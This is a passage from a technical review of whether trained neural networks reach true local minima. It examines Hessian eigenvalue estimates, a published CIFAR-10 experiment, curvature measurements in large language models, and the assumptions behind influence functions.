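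Others in this dispute treat such points as minima for practical purposes. Wei and Schwab took weights from different stages of the training runs of two CIFAR-10 image classifiers and continued from each with noise-free gradient descent until the loss was below about 0.005. This gave 2,700 end points for one network and 4,020 for the other, and the loss stayed close to zero along straight lines between consecutive end points. This suggests a connected valley rather than a series of separate saddles. However, they counted any point with a loss below the threshold as a minimum and did not test its curvature.

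A stronger reason for this view is that the usual losses cannot be negative. If the loss is 0.005, moving in any direction can lower it by at most 0.005, whatever the sign of λ_min. For someone who only wants a low training loss, the end point may be as good as a minimum even if it fails the strict definition. A small negative eigenvalue can still matter for an analysis that assumes λ_min is zero or positive.

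This argument does not apply to networks that cannot fit their data. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet has a loss well above zero and substantial negative curvature, so there is no similar limit on how far the loss could fall. The name "degenerate saddle" is just as misleading if the gradient norm is still 0.4, because the weights are then not at a stationary point. The gradient norm, λ_min and the largest decrease found along the eigenvector describe such a point better than either name.

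## A published check on CIFAR-10, examined step by step

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Geiping and colleagues report a gradient norm and a λ_min for five networks trained on CIFAR-10. They use the results to dispute the common belief that large networks have practically no poor local minima. They also prove a theorem, which supports their case much better than the experiments do.

### How a ReLU network inherits a linear minimum

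A linear classifier computes its scores as Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a vector. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth whose narrowest layer is at least as wide as the rank of A. For every local minimum of the linear classifier's training loss, such a network has a local minimum with the same outputs on the training data.

The proof constructs the weights directly:

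1. The first layer computes the linear part of the classifier, up to a rotation, and adds a bias large enough to make every hidden value positive for every training example.
2. The middle layers pass these values on unchanged.
3. The last layer undoes the rotation, subtracts the effect of the added bias and adds b.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so on the training data this network computes the same outputs as the linear classifier. The hidden values stay positive under any small enough change to the weights, so on the training data every nearby network also matches a linear classifier close to the original one. None of these has a lower loss, because the original was a local minimum.

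A network with one hidden unit, a·max(0, wx + b) + d, shows this. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 0, 0 and 1. The best straight line is x/2 + 1/3, and half its mean squared error is 1/36. The weights w = 1, b = 2, a = 1/2 and d = −2/3 reproduce this line, with hidden values of 1, 2 and 3. Because these values are all positive, the network still gives a straight line on these inputs after any small enough change to the weights. No such change can reduce the error, so the weights are a local minimum. But w = a = 1 and b = d = 0 fit the data exactly.

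Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, had already proved that networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many such minima on almost all practical datasets. Goldblum and colleagues extend the construction to any depth and note that it also works for convolutional networks. It does not apply to the experiments of Safran and Shamir, who found no poor minima once the trained network had at least two more units than the target network. Their units have no biases and their inputs follow a normal distribution, so no setting of the weights keeps a unit active for every input.

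The Hessian at an inherited minimum has zero eigenvalues if the network has more weights than the linear classifier. In the example, the four weights affect the training loss only through the slope aw and the intercept ab + d. The loss is stationary in these two numbers, so the Hessian has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and λ_min is zero. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 × 10 + 10 = 30,730 weights and biases. The Hessian of a network with a million weights therefore has at least 969,270 zero eigenvalues at such a minimum, and even a perfect measurement of λ_min could not confirm that the point is a minimum.

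### Five starting points

For the first experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier with weight decay to a loss of 1.57 and a test accuracy of 40.5%. They then used the construction above to copy it into a deeper network and continued training. The other runs started from the default random weights, biases raised by 20, or biases drawn at random from a wide range. They expected large biases to trap a network too, because large biases can keep the same units active for every training example, which makes the network linear on the training data.

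After training, they measured the gradient norm, and estimated λ_min with 500 iterations of the shifted power method on the full dataset.

| Start | Loss at start | Loss after training | Gradient norm after training | Reported λ_min after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.5963 | 0.0061 | 0.0074 | 0.0007 |
| Copied linear classifier | 1.5702 | 1.5699 | 0.0414 | 0.0156 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.204 | 2.3301 | 0.0090 | 0.0005 |
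| Biases between −50 and 50 | 51.445 | 2.3153 | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |
| Biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.209 | 0.2198 | 0.0564 | 0.0013 |

The paper concludes that a poor choice of starting weights easily leads to poor local minima. It reports a λ_max of about 24 for the default network and 113,599 for the copied classifier, and describes the poor minima as sharp. The construction probably explains much of this sharpness, because the added bias makes the hidden values large, and curvature in the last layer's weights grows with the square of those values.

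Before training, the eigenvalue search returned −1.55 for the default start, −1.74 with biases raised by 20, −430 with the widest random biases and −48 with the narrower ones. The code can therefore detect large negative eigenvalues, so the change after training is evidence that curvature this negative was no longer present, at least where λ_max was moderate.

### What 500 iterations could detect

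The estimates from here on are not from the paper, which doesn't state the number of weights, the shift, the residuals or the numerical precision of these runs. Suppose that the networks had a million weights, which would require about 330 units in the first hidden layer, and that the shift was λ_max. The exact number of weights matters little because only its logarithm enters the error bound.

*Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) gives the constant omitted from this bound in the section on Lanczos. After q iterations of the power method, the expected error in λ_min is at most 0.871 ln(n)/(q − 1) times the width of the spectrum. For 500 iterations, the bound is 2.4% of the width. This is about 0.6 for the default network, whose reported λ_min is 0.0007, and about 2,700 for the copied classifier, whose reported λ_min is 0.0156.

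These are worst cases over all matrices, and the real errors may be far smaller. But the readings can also be far off under milder assumptions. Suppose the Hessian has one negative eigenvalue and the other eigenvalues near it are close to zero. In the default network, an eigenvalue of −0.19 would typically have lowered the reading after 500 iterations by only 0.0005. For the copied classifier, an eigenvalue of −370 would have lowered it by only 0.01. An unfinished search can also return a small positive reading, as in the earlier example with a million weights.

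Rounding is a further problem for the copied classifier. Between 65,536 and 131,072, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/128, or 0.0078125, apart. If the code found the eigenvalue of the shifted matrix and then added the shift back, it could only return multiples of this step. The reported 0.0156 is two steps, and the value reported before training, 0.03125, is exactly four. Both may therefore be rounding errors around a true value of zero or below. In the default network the steps are about 0.000002, so this kind of rounding cannot explain its 0.0007.

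### Why the positive values cannot be exact

As the previous section showed, λ_min of the plain loss cannot be positive at any setting of the weights, because of the softmax symmetry. The rescaling of ReLU units also rules out a positive value at stationary points. Four of the five reported values are positive, so if they are meant as λ_min of the plain loss, they must be at least slightly wrong.

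Weight decay could make λ_min positive, but only up to the decay coefficient c. The paper doesn't give a coefficient for these runs. Another of its experiments uses 0.0005, described there as standard, and three of the readings are above that. The reported losses also suggest that the tested function included no penalty. With c = 0.0005, a total loss of 0.0061 would limit the default network's weight norm to 4.9, whereas a small residual network in the same paper had a norm of 24.5 after training with weight decay.

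Weight decay also means that the first experiment doesn't exactly match the theorem. The theorem assumes a minimum of the plain loss, but the linear classifier was trained to minimise the penalised loss. The copied network therefore started near an inherited minimum at best. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge this by writing that it "approximately conforms" to the theorem.

### Two losses that are too high for a minimum

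The final losses of 2.3301 and 2.3153 show that neither point is a local minimum, even without computing the Hessian. If the last layer's weights and biases are all zero, each of the ten classes gets a probability of 1/10 and the loss is ln 10, or 2.3026, which is lower than both final losses. With the earlier layers fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of the last layer's weights and biases, so shrinking them slightly towards zero must lower the loss. A weight-decay penalty would fall too, so these points are not minima of the penalised loss either.

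This assumes that the figures are the plain training loss at the final weights. If they are, for example, averages over the last epoch, the points might be minima after all. But then the loss and the eigenvalue in the table were computed at different weights.

These two runs also cannot have ended at inherited minima. If every unit had been active for every example, the network would have been linear on the training data. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) reports a proof by Laurent and Brecht that all minima of linear networks without a bottleneck layer are global. A minimum would therefore have a loss no higher than the 1.57 that a linear classifier reaches, but the loss in both runs was far above that.

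Two other runs have simpler explanations than a local minimum. The default network probably classified every training image correctly, as another fully connected network in the paper did. In that case, scaling up the last layer's weights lowers the loss further, and there is no minimum to reach. The run without momentum ended with the largest gradient norm of the five. Momentum with the usual coefficient of 0.9 makes steps in a steady direction ten times longer, so switching it off at the same learning rate is similar to training for a tenth of the time. The run's loss of 0.2198 may be due to unfinished training.

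### The ResNet-18 that started at zero

Goldblum and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and plain gradient descent, but report no eigenvalues for it.

| Start | Loss after training | Gradient norm after training |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.00014 | 0.01410 |
| All weights zero | 2.30259 | 0.00013 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 2.30658 | 0.00004 |
| Biases between −10 and 10 | 2.30260 | 0.00123 |
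| Biases between −50 and 50 | 2.30260 | 0.00702 |

The network with the smallest gradient norm has a loss 0.0040 above ln 10, so by the convexity argument it is not at a minimum. The same argument shows that the gradient norm must be at least 0.0040 divided by the distance of the last layer's parameters from zero. A gradient norm of 0.00004 is therefore possible only if that distance is about 90 or more. If the distance is smaller, the loss and the gradient norm cannot both come from the same function.

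The paper's caption lists all these results as local minima, including the network that started at zero. That network is probably at a degenerate saddle. With all weights at zero, every hidden value is zero and the loss is ln 10. The gradient for the last layer's weights is zero because the hidden values multiply it, and the gradient for the earlier layers is zero because it passes through the last layer's weights. The gradient for the output biases is also zero, because the ten classes have the same number of images and their contributions cancel. Gradient descent cannot leave a point with zero gradient, so the constant loss is not evidence of a minimum.

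The measured gradient norm at the start was 0.00025 instead of zero. A slight class imbalance could be the cause. With batches of 128 or 256, skipping the last, incomplete batch leaves out 80 of the 50,000 images, which would typically produce a norm of 0.00017. On CIFAR-100 the same omission would give about 0.00018, and the paper reports 0.00019 there for both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network. If this is the cause, norms around 0.0002 in these tables are indistinguishable from zero.

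To get below ln 10, the network must give different outputs for different images. Even along its shortcuts, a standard ResNet-18 passes each image through four convolutions and the last layer. Near zero, the part of the output that depends on the image is therefore a product of at least five small weights. If each has size t, suitable signs in the last layer lower the loss by an amount of order t⁵, or of a higher order if the scales in the normalisation layers are also zero. Some points arbitrarily close to zero therefore have a lower loss, but the Hessian at zero does not reveal them. Ignoring the ReLU kinks, its only nonzero eigenvalues are nine equal to 0.1, which come from the output biases. The three-weight loss in the first section has the same kind of saddle at the origin.

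On CIFAR-100, the zero starts and most of the starts with large biases ended at a loss of 4.60517, or ln 100, which is the loss from giving all 100 classes equal probability. Some of these points may be genuine but trivial minima. As Goldblum and colleagues note, if every ReLU in a layer receives a negative input for every example, small changes to the earlier weights have no effect on the loss. Two fully connected networks with random biases stopped at losses of 2.16 and 2.58 with gradient norms above 0.09, which looks more like unfinished training.

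### How to rerun the check

The theorem establishes, independently of these measurements, that poor local minima exist wherever a linear classifier has a minimum and the network can do better. The default run confirms that the network can do better on CIFAR-10. The experiments could add evidence that training gets stuck in such minima, and the run from the copied classifier is the most relevant to this. Its loss fell by only 0.0003, and all hidden values were still positive at the end. But with a λ_max of 113,599, gradient descent without momentum is stable only for learning rates below 0.000018. At that rate, the gradient along a direction with curvature 0.01 takes over five million steps to shrink by a factor of e. The loss may therefore have barely changed because training was slow, rather than because it was stuck.

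A better test for this run avoids the network's Hessian. Since all hidden values are positive, one can multiply the layers into a single linear classifier and measure the gradient of the plain loss with respect to its 30,730 weights and biases. That problem is convex, so if the gradient is zero, the classifier's loss is at a global minimum. The network is then at a local minimum, by the second half of the theorem's proof. If the gradient is small but not zero, training the linear classifier further shows how far the loss can still fall.

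The other runs need a more general check:

- Test the plain loss on all 50,000 images, in double precision. Near 113,599, neighbouring double-precision numbers are only about 10⁻¹¹ apart.
- Multiply the last layer by 0.99 and by 1.01 and recompute the loss. If it falls clearly in either case, the point is not a minimum.
- Count the units that are active for all training images and those that are active for none, to tell a linear network from a dead one.
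- Replace the power method with Lanczos. By the probability bound in the section on that method, 500 products would give a reading of zero or less with 99% probability if λ_min were −0.0035 or lower for the default network, or −16 or lower for the copied classifier.
- Publish the number of weights and the residual with the estimate of λ_min.

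## Large language models: cost, sampling error and what has been measured

An image classifier that trains for 200 epochs computes each example's gradient 200 times, so one Hessian-vector product over its whole training set adds only 1% to 2% to the computation. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, which takes about one gradient evaluation per token. A single product over all the text therefore takes as much computation as two training runs if it is computed with central differences, or about three if it is computed with automatic differentiation. A Lanczos run of 100 products would require the computation of 200 to 300 training runs.

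Granziol and Juarev timed one Hessian-vector product for a Qwen language model with 32 billion weights. Over 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs. At that speed, a product over a trillion tokens would take the same machine four and a half years, while 100 products over the 64 sequences would take 16 minutes. The check is therefore practical only on a small sample of the data, and the main difficulty is working out what one can conclude from a sample.

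A model of this size also has to be split across several GPUs. Granziol and Juarev compute the central difference without assembling the weights in one place. Each GPU adds its part of εv to its part of the weights, and the GPUs together run an ordinary gradient pass. They then subtract 2εv, run a second pass and restore the original weights. This requires the same communication between GPUs as computing two gradients. Going from one GPU to eight made a Hessian-vector product 5.7 times faster for a model with 600 million weights, and the rest of a Lanczos step added less than 2% to the time.

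Memory is a tighter limit than time. At 16 bits per number, one Lanczos vector for 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes, so 100 of them need 6.4 terabytes. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in bfloat16 hardly changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, as long as inner products stayed in float32. This takes half the memory of storing them in float32, but the largest models still leave room for only a few vectors.

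### Why a single batch makes λ_min too negative

Let H_B be the Hessian of the loss on a random batch, and H the Hessian of the loss on all the data. For any unit vector v, λ_min(H_B) is at most vᵀH_Bv. Now let v be the eigenvector that belongs to λ_min(H), and average both sides over many batches. The average of H_B is H, so the right-hand side becomes vᵀHv, which is λ_min(H). Therefore

E[λ_min(H_B)] ≤ λ_min(H).

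The smallest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_min, is a concave function of the matrix, so its average over random batches is at or below its value for the full loss. This bias arises because the direction of lowest curvature can differ from batch to batch, while the full-loss value is measured along one direction for all the data.

Suppose the data consists of two equal batches, one with a diagonal Hessian with entries 3 and −1, and the other with entries −1 and 3. Each batch has a λ_min of −1, but the average Hessian has entries 1 and 1, so the full loss curves upward in every direction. A negative λ_min from one batch therefore proves that the weights are not at a minimum of that batch's loss, but it proves little about the full loss.

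The bias can be large even when every entry of the Hessian is accurate. If the sampling errors of the entries are independent, with a standard deviation of s for one sequence and s/√B for a batch of B, random matrix theory predicts that the matrix of errors alone has eigenvalues between about −2s√(n/B) and 2s√(n/B), where n is the number of weights. For a billion weights and s = 0.0001, the lower end is −0.28 with 512 sequences and −0.028 with 51,200. The errors in a real network are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why a hundred times more data may narrow the spread only tenfold. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* found that the widening in image classifiers affected both the bulk and the largest eigenvalues.

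### A floor and a ceiling for the true value

Finding the direction on one batch and measuring the curvature on others removes most of the bias. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, using the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues from a batch of 512 images. The curvature along these vectors was about ten times as high on that batch as on the full data, but on other batches it was close to the full-data value. They describe this as regression to the mean, since a direction that is extreme for one batch is usually less extreme for the next. The bias was weaker with batches of 2,048.

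For the smallest eigenvalue, the two ways of measuring give limits on both sides. If v is a unit vector chosen without looking at the fresh batches, then

E[λ_min(H_B)] ≤ λ_min(H) ≤ E[vᵀH_Bv].

Suppose the λ_min readings from ten batches average −12, with a standard deviation of 3, and the curvature along a fixed v averages −0.5 over 100 fresh batches, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard errors of these means are about 0.95 and 0.2. Allowing two standard errors on each side puts λ_min(H) between about −14 and −0.1, so the full loss very probably has negative curvature.

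The upper bound takes little computation, because three evaluations of the loss on each fresh batch are enough to estimate the curvature along v. The lower bound is harder to get right, because an unfinished Lanczos run returns a value above λ_min(H_B). It requires either converged runs or the lower bounds on λ_min(H_B) described in the section on Lanczos.

The gap between the two limits depends on whether different batches share their directions of negative curvature. They largely did in the LeNet that Alain and colleagues studied. The ten largest and ten smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, computed on a fixed 5% of the training images, were close enough to those from the full set for that study's purposes. Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten batches at one checkpoint of a language model. The top eigenvectors were similar from batch to batch, but the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular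 to each other, and λ_min varied widely. A direction of negative curvature found on one such batch will probably show little curvature on another, so failing to confirm it there is weak evidence that the full loss has no negative curvature.

Granziol and Juarev report that increasing the number of texts from 1,000 to 30,000 did not meaningfully change the spectrum of Pythia-160M. This need not conflict with the result of Cai and colleagues, because a density plot can stay the same while the lowest eigenvalue changes, and the two studies used different coordinates for the weights.

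### A power method that changes batches at every step

Cai and colleagues developed a method that avoids choosing a direction to suit one batch. They wanted λ_min for the expected loss over the source of the data, which is what training for a single pass tries to minimise. Their matrix is

A = P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2) + cI,

where P holds Adam's divisors, as in the second section, and c is the weight-decay coefficient. The method looks for the smallest shift λ that makes A + λI free of negative eigenvalues, which is −λ_min(A) if λ_min(A) is negative:

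1. Choose an interval from 0 to Λ that should contain the answer, and take its midpoint as λ.
2. Start from the optimiser's momentum, scaled to length 1, and call it x.
3. Draw a new batch, compute its curvature matrix times x, and replace x by x − η_p(A_Bx + λx), where η_p is a small step size. Repeat up to T times.
4. If the length of x exceeds a cutoff, λ was too small to cancel the negative curvature, so continue with the upper half of the interval. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
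5. After N rounds, report minus the upper end of the interval as λ_min.

Because x does not depend on the next batch, A_Bx equals Ax on average. The component of x along a direction with negative average curvature grows at almost every step, while components along directions that curve downward only for a single batch do not keep growing.

Their theorem bounds the error by the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to η_p log(2N) and comes from the differences between batches. The second is proportional to 1/(η_pT), because a negative eigenvalue near zero may not push x past the cutoff within T steps. The third is Λ/2^N, the width of the final interval. Reducing the step size η_p decreases the first term but increases the second. With the best step size, the sum of these two terms shrinks like √(log(2N)/T), so halving it takes about four times as many steps. Most of the experiments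 used 100 steps per round for the smallest model and 50 for the larger ones.

### Negative curvature during pre-training

Cai and colleagues applied this method to the more than 3,000 checkpoints of GPT-style models from the section on the gradient norm. Most runs used FineWeb, a collection of web text, and AdamW, with a learning rate that rose during a warm-up over the first 4% of steps, stayed constant, and fell during the last 20%. The estimate of λ_min was negative throughout, and after the warm-up the saddleness, the ratio of the strongest downward to the strongest upward curvature, was usually below 0.1. Cai and colleagues call this state the edge of convexity.

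The negative curvature weakened as the learning rate fell. In runs of the smallest model with a linear decay, λ_min was about −850 while the learning rate was constant, and between −540 and −56 once the rate was below half its peak. Saddleness fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less, so the downward curvature shrank faster than the upward curvature. This is consistent with a run settling towards the floor of a valley, but none of these measurements shows that it got there.

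Saddleness was also 0.1 or higher at some checkpoints. For each of the three larger models, it was below 0.1 at 26 or 27 of the 30 checkpoints from runs with the three lowest peak learning rates. For the model with 104 million weights, it was below 0.1 at 44 of the 60 checkpoints from runs with peak learning rates up to 0.01. Saddleness exceeded 0.7 at some checkpoints with very high learning rates, but those rates also led to a higher final loss, so they are less relevant to a well-tuned run.

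### How far to trust these readings

The estimate is always negative, so its sign gives no information about the curvature. The upper end of the interval starts at Λ and can at most halve in each round, so it never reaches zero. If Λ were 1,000 and N were 10, a network with positive curvature in every direction would still produce an estimate of about −1. The theorem assumes that λ_min is negative and gives no guarantee otherwise. Only an estimate with a magnitude well above Λ/2^N can be evidence of negative curvature.

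Noise can also look like negative curvature. Suppose A is zero, but each batch adds an error of length s to A_Bx, at right angles to x. The squared length of x then grows by a factor of 1 + η_p²s² per step, although no direction has negative average curvature. A shift of λ shrinks the squared length by a fraction of about 2η_pλ per step, so in a long run the noise looks like an eigenvalue of −η_ps²/2. For η_p = 0.0001 and s = 2,000, this is −200, which is much smaller in magnitude than −850 but within the range of the readings after the decay.

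The limited number of steps has the opposite effect and can hide negative curvature. A λ_min of −850 and a saddleness of 0.09 imply a λ_max of about 9,400, and the theorem requires η_p to be at most 1/(λ_max + Λ). With Λ = 1,000, a cutoff of 2, 100 steps and a starting overlap of 0.01, the second error term is about 640. These settings are only illustrative, but under them a measured λ_min of −850 could correspond to a true value near −1,500.

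Simulations by Cai and colleagues also make it likely that the negative curvature is real. In these simulations, which tested for the edge of stability, training diverged at every learning rate they tried unless they cancelled the negative curvature, while the real run was stable. Negative curvature makes the simulation diverge at any learning rate, but noise of the kind just described adds growth proportional to the square of the step size, so it should become harmless at low rates.

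The second fact follows from the design of the models. They normalise the query and key vectors in their attention layers, so multiplying the weights that produce these vectors by a positive number leaves the loss unchanged. As explained in the section on near-zero eigenvalues, H must then have a negative eigenvalue wherever the gradient in these weights is not zero. This supports the negative sign of λ_min but not its size, because such an eigenvalue could be tiny. To check the size, one could fix an x from a round that passed the cutoff and average the curvature along it over new batches.

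By the rules in the second section, if A has a negative eigenvalue, so does H. But the sizes of A's eigenvalues apply only in Adam's coordinates, so −850 cannot be compared with an eigenvalue of the plain Hessian, and saddleness can differ between A and H.

Cai and colleagues measured curvature on text that none of the runs had trained on, after removing the roughly 6% of sequences that contained rare tokens. Adam divides by a very small number for the weights of a token it has rarely seen, so one such token can dominate the largest eigenvalues. For a model trained in a single pass, fresh text from the same source is suitable for estimating the expected loss, so the main concern is the filter, which excludes the most extreme curvature of rare tokens from the measurements.

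### How much the negative curvature affects training

A genuine negative eigenvalue can still have little influence on the loss. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of this. They trained a language model with about 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of the run. From each checkpoint, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, then evaluated the resulting weights on the actual loss. The approximation used the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, so it had no negative curvature.

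With a batch size of 64, the approximation failed almost immediately when Meterez and colleagues started from the middle of the run. From the checkpoint at 80%, it predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for a further 5.2% of the token budget, and from the checkpoint at 90% for a further 8.4%. Leaving out the negative curvature therefore made little difference to progress late in training. The early failures could come from the missing negative curvature or from changes in the curvature as the weights moved. They leave the study of the negative curvature to future work.

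This result concerns the loss over the next few hundred million tokens of ordinary training. The experiment did not test a method that deliberately follows the directions of negative curvature, which might lower the loss further.

### Spectra of models with up to 120 billion weights

*HessFormer* (2025) introduced software for estimating the Hessian spectrum of large models and applied it to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. The software could not go beyond ten Lanczos steps, because the vectors stopped being perpendicular and false duplicates of eigenvalues appeared. The results come from too few random starting vectors to average and were not repeated with other data. On a 32-billion-weight model, a newer method by Granziol and Juarev computed a Hessian-vector product in 22 seconds, compared with 90 for *HessFormer*, while using a batch 2.5 times as large.

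Granziol and Juarev then estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They used WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 64 tokens, and took ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalising the vectors. Their plot of the spectrum shows very large negative eigenvalues. They conclude that the model has not memorised this text, because the loss on it falls steeply in some directions. They call the plot "only indicative" because the training data are unknown.

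Ten Lanczos steps can reveal negative curvature but are far too few to rule it out. By the estimate in the section on Lanczos, a random start in 120 billion dimensions needs about ten steps to detect a negative eigenvalue half the size of λ_max. Cai and colleagues typically found a saddleness of 0.1 or less, though in other coordinates, and at that level ten steps would normally miss the negative eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues similarly object that 10 to 20 steps resolve the tails of the spectrum poorly.

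It is therefore surprising that such a short run found large negative eigenvalues, and rounding is one possible cause. The central difference used a step of 0.0001, which, spread over 120 billion weights, changes a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is even less than the change that float32 probably rounded away in the failed test on Pythia-160M. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious signs of rounding errors, but repeating the run with a larger step would be a better test. So would comparing the loss at θ + sv, θ and θ − sv, where v is the eigenvector they found.

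Working on one layer at a time would save memory and allow more steps, but it would leave out most of the Hessian. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a model with 600 million weights by a random vector, and compared the result in each of its 28 layers with the product from that layer's own block. The relative error averaged 0.94. Measured by squared length, a layer's own block supplied only about a tenth of the product, and interactions with other layers supplied the rest. For a model fine-tuned on computer code, the two products were almost perpendicular. Positive curvature in every block would therefore be weak evidence of positive curvature in the whole network.

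### Text from another source

Even a perfect measurement on WikiText-2 could not show whether the 120-billion-weight model finished training at a minimum of the training loss, because the loss on Wikipedia articles and the loss on the training data are different functions of the weights. As the toy example in the second section showed, a minimum of one is not necessarily a stationary point of the other.

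Unfamiliar text probably also makes the curvature more negative. Negative curvature can come only from the part of the Hessian weighted by the model's prediction errors, which are usually larger on unfamiliar text. Using sequences of only 64 tokens increases the errors further, because the first tokens have little context and are hard to predict. A model with little negative curvature on its training data could therefore show much more on WikiText-2.

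Developers usually train a released model further after pre-training, for example to follow instructions or to earn rewards on reasoning problems. The final weights come from training on a different objective, so there is no reason to expect the gradient of the next-token prediction loss to be zero, even on the pre-training text. If the developer of an open-weight model has published neither the data nor the final objective, outsiders can measure curvature but cannot test whether training ended at a minimum.

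### The saddle points in low-precision training

Li and colleagues, whose work on weights rounded to between one and four bits is mentioned in the section on Lanczos, did have the training data. They used 200,000 tokens and 200 random starting vectors, with 100 Lanczos steps per vector. If a Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as three gradients, one such spectrum takes as much as training on 12 billion tokens. Their full training runs used up to 20 billion tokens, so few groups will repeat this calculation at many checkpoints.

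Their claim about saddle points rests on a balanced mixture of positive and negative eigenvalues. The transformer layers of the original model had this mixture before any rounding, so it is not specific to low precision. The embedding layer, which they did not round, had no negative eigenvalues.

Sampling error could explain part of the balance between positive and negative eigenvalues. Random errors in a symmetric matrix create both in about equal numbers, and 200,000 tokens is a small sample for a billion weights. Repeating the measurement with 800,000 tokens would help to distinguish sampling error from real curvature, because eigenvalues caused by independent sampling errors should shrink by about half, while real ones should stay the same.

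The gradient was also large for a saddle point. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, the norm of a billion weights is about 630, and the relative gradient norms of 0.001 to 0.01 correspond to gradient norms between 0.6 and 6. With the λ_max of about 6 that Li and colleagues found at three bits, a single gradient step could reduce the loss by about 0.03 even at the lower gradient norm. This argument fails if the reported gradients consist mostly of batch noise, which is a further reason to estimate the norm from independent batches.

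Rounding also changes what the Hessian describes. The loss of the rounded network is constant as long as no weight crosses a rounding boundary, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which takes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the unrounded ones. Differentiating this substitute gradient in the same way gives the curvature of an ordinary network at the rounded weights. This curvature does not show that the rounded network's loss has a saddle point at those weights, but it may well help explain slow training, and the remedies that Li and colleagues derived from it sped training up by as much as four times.

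### Which statements are defensible

Ruling out a minimum is much easier than finding the lowest curvature of a large model. Estimating ‖∇L‖² from enough pairs of independent batches takes far less computation than a thousand Hessian-vector products. If the estimate is clearly positive, the weights are not at a stationary point of the expected loss, whatever λ_min is. Claims about curvature need more evidence, as the table shows.

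| Statement | Evidence it requires | Feasibility for large models |
|---|---|---|
| The loss on this sample curves downward in some direction | A Rayleigh quotient on a fixed sample that is negative by more than the numerical error | Feasible for models with over 100 billion weights, if the step size is suitable |
| The expected training loss curves downward in some direction | Negative average curvature along a fixed direction, over fresh batches from the source of the training data | Feasible if the data are available, but a suitable direction may be hard to find |
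| The downward curvature is small compared with λ_max | A floor from many converged batch readings, or a method that changes batches at every step, with the coordinates stated | Estimates exist for models with up to 787 million weights |
| λ_min of the expected loss is at least −δ | Lower bounds on λ_min for many independent batches, averaged | Possible in principle, but δ will be large unless the batches are very large |
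| The weights are at a local minimum | A gradient of zero and proof that no nearby point has a lower loss | Out of reach |

The last row could not be attained even with unlimited computing time for the eigenvalues. If the output layer has its own weights and the hidden width is 4,096, the softmax symmetry gives the Hessian of the plain loss at least 4,096 zero eigenvalues. λ_min therefore cannot be positive, and a sample can only show that it lies in some range around or below zero. The strongest defensible statement in favour of a minimum is that the estimated gradient norm is below a stated tolerance and that, with stated confidence, λ_min is no lower than a stated value on data from the training source.

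## What the result is needed for, and what to do when the check fails

Several methods for analysing trained networks assume that training ended at a local minimum. They rely on different parts of that assumption, so some can still suit a network that fails the full check. Most users change the method instead of checking the assumption, either by adding curvature until the Hessian is positive definite or by replacing the loss with a function constructed to have a minimum at the current weights.

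### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the weights would change if one removed a single training example and trained again. Let b be the gradient of that example's loss at the trained weights. If the average gradient over all N examples is zero, removing the example leaves a gradient of −b/N, and the Newton step that cancels it moves the weights by

H⁻¹b/N.

The formula requires a stationary point with an invertible Hessian, but the point need not be a minimum. At a saddle, the formula describes how the saddle point moves when the data change, which is of little use for predicting where a new training run would end. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) derives a closely related formula for changes to the training targets under the same conditions. On three tabular datasets, that formula's predictions for networks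 with smooth activations matched refitted networks with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00.

A leftover gradient can hide the effect of removing one training example. If there are N = 50,000 examples and one example's gradient b has norm 10, removing that example changes the average gradient by 0.0002. A leftover gradient of 0.4 is 2,000 times larger. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that retraining without the example then mostly shows the effect of training for longer.

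Eigenvalues near zero cause a different problem, because a tiny error in one can reverse the prediction. If b has a component of 0.1 along an eigenvector, the formula moves the weights along it by 0.0000002 for an eigenvalue of 10, by 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.000001, and by −2 for −0.000001. Zero eigenvalues from the softmax and ReLU symmetries are harmless. Each example's loss is constant along those directions, so b has no component there and one can leave those directions out of the inverse.

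Negative eigenvalues also break the usual way of computing H⁻¹b, which repeats the update x ← x + η(b − Hx). Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, a step size η of 0.01 multiplies the error by 1.01 at each step, or by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) therefore inverts H + τI, where the damping τ is positive. This works if τ is larger than −λ_min.

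Most current work replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so G + τI is invertible for any positive τ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this substitution as standard practice, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models. The calculation doesn't require λ_min, but its result no longer estimates the effect of removing the example and retraining.

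### What damped influence functions predict

Bae and colleagues divide the difference between an influence estimate and actual retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, because retraining from the original starting weights can end at a different solution from training on from the current ones;
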